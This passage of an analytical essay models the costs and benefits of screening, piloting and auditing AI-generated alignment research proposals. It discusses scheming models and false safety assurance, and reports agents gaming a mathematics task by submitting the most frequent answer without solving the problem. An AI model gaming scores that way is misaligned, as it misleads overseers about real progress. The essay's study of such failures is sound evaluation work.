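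The closest expert estimate is about researchers who make AI more capable. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. A factor of 3.25 came from experiment selection, which includes thinking of experiments, choosing between them and interpreting the results.

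Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that skill is lognormal and that the best researcher is the top one of 1,000. Under those assumptions, the survey's factor of 3.25 implies that the standard deviation of log skill between researchers is about 0.36, close to the 0.46 that Sinatra and colleagues found between physicists. But most of the inequality in physicists' citations was between papers by the same person, so the survey is only weak evidence of how much ideas differ.

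The factor of 3.25 is compatible with very different spreads. Suppose everyone carries out the 1% of ideas they rate highest, and the median researcher has a predictive validity ρ of 0.3. The best researchers would get 3.25 times as much value per idea as the median researcher if their ρ were 0.85 and ideas had σ = 1, or if their ρ were 0.62 and ideas had σ = 2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also think an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better at experiment selection than the best humans. Better ranking alone could not produce that gain under these assumptions. At σ = 2, even a perfect judge would get only 2.7 times as much value from the same pool as a judge with a ρ of 0.62. The rest would have to come from better ideas or a much heavier tail.

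### How people can check each kind of research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improved | Making a model cheat less often on a benchmark |
| Normal science | Run experiments and interpret them | Testing whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave more widely |
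| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether a safety plan would work for future systems |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science, because experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. Alignment experiments have the added advantage of running at computer speed. The record is much weaker in philosophy and forecasting, where experts still disagree, and Carlsmith expects evaluation to be hardest for alignment work that resembles those fields.

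Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions. Before anyone can run a benchmark for deception, for example, someone has to define deception well enough to be confident that the benchmark measures it. Africa expected AI to help by suggesting definitions, but not to replace human judgement about them within 18 months. This is a personal forecast, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence on this kind of work thin.

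A single project can involve all three kinds of research. The score of a new training method is easy to check, but whether a higher score means a safer model is a conceptual question.

### When a wrong result is worse than none

A wrong result that other people rely on can do especially great harm in safety research. In Carlsmith's comparison, a flaw in capabilities research might ruin a training run, which the company can repeat. If the flaw is instead in the argument that a powerful model is safe, the company may not discover it until the model has caused a catastrophe.

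*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for research done by AI agents. It assumes that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not pursuing a hidden goal. Their research still has to support an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is safe. Researchers can't test this directly by deploying the model where it could do serious harm, so they have to judge how much indirect evidence reveals. Human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong.

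Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. And they may produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

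Even correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment if they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each report a favourable result, which would be certain if the model were safe and have a 50% chance if it were scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a false assumption that would make all ten results favourable whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%.

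Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment cannot rely on trial and error to correct its mistakes. Their conclusion is convincing for the final decision to deploy a dangerous model, but less so for an ordinary experiment, because other researchers can still find its errors before anyone acts on it. No one has yet measured how much harder AI errors are to catch. Bowkis and colleagues say many are still relatively easy to find, and they propose an experiment in which one team hides errors in papers and another looks for them.

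Under the lognormal model, no project has negative value, but the break-even rule can include expected harm as an extra cost. If a project has a 1% chance of producing a false result that does $5 million of damage, the expected harm is $50,000, so the project has to be worth $50,000 more to break even.

### Two cases with assumed values

The benchmark case is a trial like those run by Chen and colleagues, each of which trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. The fellowship case follows the terms that Baig and colleagues gave their reviewers: two people for four months, each with $15,000 a month for computing.

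| | Benchmark trial | Fellowship project |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $4 (assumes one hour at $4, including evaluation) | $120,000 |
| Pay and overheads | None | $80,000 (assumes $10,000 per person per month) |
| Total cost | $4 | $200,000 |
| Log-spread σ | 2 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) |
| Predictive validity ρ | 0.3 (assumed) | 0.3 (assumed) |

The average value of an unscreened proposal, m, is also unknown. But the cost of a trial limits how much screening can be worth, whatever m is. Screening helps most when the average proposal is worth exactly what it costs to try, because the laboratory then has no better default than trying everything or nothing. The break-even rule gives the gain per proposal at that point as

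c × (2Φ(ρσ/2) - 1)

where c is the cost of a trial. The table shows this maximum.

| Cost of a trial | ρσ = 0.3 | ρσ = 0.6 | ρσ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0.48 | $0.94 | $2.19 |
| $40 | $4.77 | $9.43 | $21.87 |
| $200,000 | $23,800 | $47,200 | $109,300 |

#### The benchmark trial

At ρσ = 0.6, screening a benchmark idea is worth at most 94 cents. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, so 94 cents buys 23 seconds of a researcher's time. Even if the trial cost ten times as much, screening would be worth less than four minutes of that time. It is therefore not worth paying a person to read these proposals to decide which to try. A language model can still screen them if it costs only a few cents per proposal, and it can also remove duplicates.

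In Baig and colleagues' review process, four researchers each spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which would cost $100 at the same rate. At ρσ = 0.6, that review can't pay for itself unless a trial costs more than about $420.

These figures assume that the values of good methods add up. If the laboratory will use only the best method for each problem, it should continue only if the improvement from a new best method is worth more than the cost of finding one. After 150 independent and equally promising trials, the next has a 1 in 151 chance of being the best so far, so finding a new best method costs about $600 on average. Chen and colleagues' agents built on earlier results, which may make a new best method more likely, but repeated ideas make it less likely.

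Harm could reverse the conclusion. If the laboratory automatically adopted methods with good scores, and one trial in 1,000 caused $100,000 of damage, the expected harm per trial would be $100, 25 times what the trial costs. A separate check that caught 99% of the harmful methods before adoption would reduce the expected harm to $1.

#### The fellowship project

For a fellowship project, the share of proposals worth carrying out depends heavily on their average value.

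| Average value of an unscreened proposal | ρσ = 0.3 | ρσ = 0.6 | ρσ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Almost none | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| $100,000 | 0.7% | 7.3% | 11% |
| $200,000 | 44% | 38% | 23% |
| $400,000 | 98% | 80% | 39% |

With σ = 1, the middle column also describes a ρ of 0.6 and the left column a ρ of 0.3. In the base case, an average proposal is worth $100,000, half of what it costs to carry out. With 100 proposals and ρσ = 0.6, the laboratory would carry out about seven, spend $1.5 million and gain about $500,000 after costs. That gain averages $5,000 for each of the 100 proposals, so a $100 review is clearly worthwhile. At ρσ = 0.3 the gain is only about $150 per proposal, and the review would use up most of it.

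Other assumptions also change the base case of 7.3%:

- If pay and overheads are $5,000 per person per month, the share rises to 14%. If they are $20,000, it falls to 2.2%.
- If each AI idea takes the place of a human idea that would have gained $100,000 after costs, it falls to 1.7%.
- If each project adds $50,000 of expected harm, it falls to 3.4%. With $200,000 of expected harm, it falls to 0.5%.

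The calculation shows that careful review can be worthwhile before a fellowship project but almost never is before a benchmark trial. No laboratory knows the input values well enough to treat 7.3% as a recommendation.

### The case for accepting few proposals

Few people can judge alignment research, and every accepted project produces a result that some of them have to check. If AI agents produce results faster than people can check them, reviewers will either fall behind or become careless. More projects also mean more chances of false assurance that an AI system is safe. A lab that accepts only a few proposals can examine each result thoroughly.

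The weakness in this argument is that a filter on proposals controls what the laboratory tries, while most of the harm comes from the results people later rely on. A weak evaluator can't tell in advance which proposals will lead to false results. If some proposals are persuasive but wrong, very strict selection can increase their share of the projects. Limiting the number of results that people rely on addresses both the shortage of reviewers and the danger of false assurance, without requiring the laboratory to reject cheap experiments.

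Alignment researchers have debated online whether a filter needs high precision more than high recall. Precision is the share of accepted proposals that are good, and recall is the share of good proposals that the filter accepts. One participant argued that precision matters much more, because a laboratory can use more computing to replace the good ideas it missed, but nothing makes up for accepting a bad one.

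Suppose that one proposal in 100 is good, and the filter accepts 20% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. From 1,000 proposals, it accepts two good ones and about ten bad ones. From 10,000, it accepts about 20 good ones and 99 bad ones. Generating more proposals makes up for the low recall, but precision stays at about 17%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the filter would have to accept only about one in 4,500 bad proposals. The evidence on reviewers and LLM judges gives no reason to expect that they could do this by reading the proposal alone.

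The argument holds for results that people will rely on, but for choosing what to try, it depends on three conditions. The missed ideas must be replaceable, which is doubtful if one idea is worth more than the rest combined. The generator must keep producing new ideas instead of repeating old ones. The filter's errors must be partly random, because if it always rejects the same kind of good idea, generating more ideas won't get that kind through.

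The same debate covered whether people can recognise a good alignment proposal. One side argued that far more documents look like good proposals than are good, so someone searching for one that looks good will usually find a bad one. The other side replied that this would apply equally to human authors, and that the result depends on how the author searches and how long the evaluator has to look for flaws. Carlsmith similarly argues that people trust a colleague's research partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right, and that they have less evidence of this for an AI.

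### The case for trying many

If judges are weak and trials are cheap, the laboratory should use experiments to select ideas. Wen, Qiu and colleagues provide some support for this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They asked nine AI agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the fraction of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

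The agents also succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so a filter based on those expectations could have rejected approaches that worked. But the report does not give the failure rate for approaches the researchers expected to succeed, so it does not show that their expectations were useless.

Trials that are easy to run also produce misleading successes. In a mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without solving the intended problem. Limiting submissions prevented such exploits only when the limit was very low, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

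The case for trying many ideas is therefore strong for benchmark research, as long as a good score leads only to further tests. It is weaker for fellowship projects, which cost 50,000 times as much, and it hardly applies to conceptual research. An agent can write 1,000 arguments about whether a safety plan would work, but there is no cheap trial for choosing between them.

### The case for improving evaluation first

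Better evaluation makes every later choice more accurate. In the base fellowship case with 100 proposals, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the gain from about $500,000 to $1.15 million. The laboratory could therefore spend the cost of three fellowship projects on that improvement and still break even. For benchmark ideas, the same improvement is worth at most 30 cents per idea, so the money is better spent on the benchmark.

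Carlsmith suggests using automated empirical research to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. For example, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also withhold recent results from a model and test whether non-experts can use the model to reach those results. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests with finished research projects whose results the model has not seen.

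It is hard to know whether an evaluator that passes these tests will also be right when nobody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training a model to predict the results of honesty tests helps only if those tests measure honesty. Breaking a hard question into easier ones may still leave a few that experts disagree about. Carlsmith accepts that some conceptual work will be necessary on the way to superintelligence, but is cautiously optimistic that AI can first reach the level of top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

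Waiting also has a drawback, since Carlsmith expects that safety research may have to keep up with rapid progress in AI capabilities. For empirical work, the laboratory doesn't have to wait, because trying many ideas produces the data needed to measure and improve the evaluator. Trials in conceptual research don't provide such data, so the case for improving evaluation first is much stronger there.

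### Pilots

Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents cost $22 an hour, so a $10,000 budget for piloting a fellowship proposal would pay for about 450 hours of agent work.

Suppose a laboratory pilots all 100 proposals in the base case at that price. If the pilots raise ρ from 0.3 to 0.6, the gain after all costs rises from about $500,000 to $1.7 million. If they raise ρ only to 0.4, the gain falls to about $150,000, and the laboratory would do better without the pilots. Piloting everything would also lose money if σ were 1, even if ρ rose to 0.6. The laboratory can reduce this risk by piloting only the better proposals. Pilots are much less useful for ideas without a measurable early result.

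### Audits of rejected ideas

A lab can also try a random sample of the rejected proposals to find out what its filter misses. The people who carry out and score the projects should not know which ones had been rejected, or they may put less effort into them.

Suppose a filter rejects 900 of 1,000 proposals, and the laboratory tries 45 randomly chosen rejects. Each one tried represents 20 rejected proposals, so if three succeed, the best estimate is that the filter rejected 60 good ideas, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 164. A larger sample would narrow this range.

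A laboratory needs to test about 85 randomly chosen proposals with a range of scores to have an 80% chance of detecting a ρ of 0.3. Testing them costs $340 with benchmark trials and $17 million with fellowship projects. An audit of fellowship proposals would therefore have to use pilots, which would cost $850,000 at $10,000 each. The audit would then measure how well the filter predicts pilot results, which may differ from the proposals' final value.

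It is even harder to check whether the filter rejects exceptional ideas. If one rejected idea in 1,000 is exceptional, a random sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including one, and the laboratory would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At $4 per trial, that costs $12,000. If trials are much more expensive, an audit can measure the filter's ordinary errors but not whether it rejects exceptional ideas.

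### Diversity quotas

A lab could reserve places on its list for different kinds of idea, so that one popular approach doesn't fill it. The evidence that this improves results is mixed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different direction. These agents improved faster and reached a higher final score than nine agents without assigned directions, most of which soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training. But Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents different human ideas to start from. Their agents could abandon the assigned idea after trying it, which may explain part of the difference.

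When the evaluator is weak, a quota for each family of proposals may reduce average value only slightly. Suppose 100 proposals fall into ten equally good families. At ρσ = 0.6, choosing the best-scored proposal from each family gives an average value about a tenth lower than choosing the ten best-scored proposals overall. The laboratory's results are then less likely to depend on the same assumption, which matters for the overall safety assessment even if no single project turns out better. For this to work, the families have to differ in their assumptions and methods, not just their topics.

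### Separate thresholds for trying and relying

The laboratory should require much stronger evidence to rely on a result than to try an idea. In the base fellowship case, a proposal that just reaches the break-even score is worth trying even though it has only a 17% chance of being worth its cost.

Relying on a result is worthwhile only if the probability that it is correct exceeds

H/(H + B)

where B is the benefit of relying on a correct result and H is the harm of relying on a wrong one. If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the probability has to exceed 90%. If it would be 99 times the benefit, the probability has to exceed 99%.

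Evidence for relying on a result should come from tests that weren't used to select it. Chen and colleagues selected methods for final testing partly by their scores on a hidden benchmark, so luck could have inflated those scores. They therefore used behavioural audits, which had not influenced the selection, as the final test. But Anthropic cautions that such audits only approximate real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

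A method that works in one experiment can also fail on a larger system. One of the best methods that Wen, Qiu and colleagues' agents found recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did not adapt the method well enough, so it may still be worth another trial, but the original score was not enough reason to rely on it.
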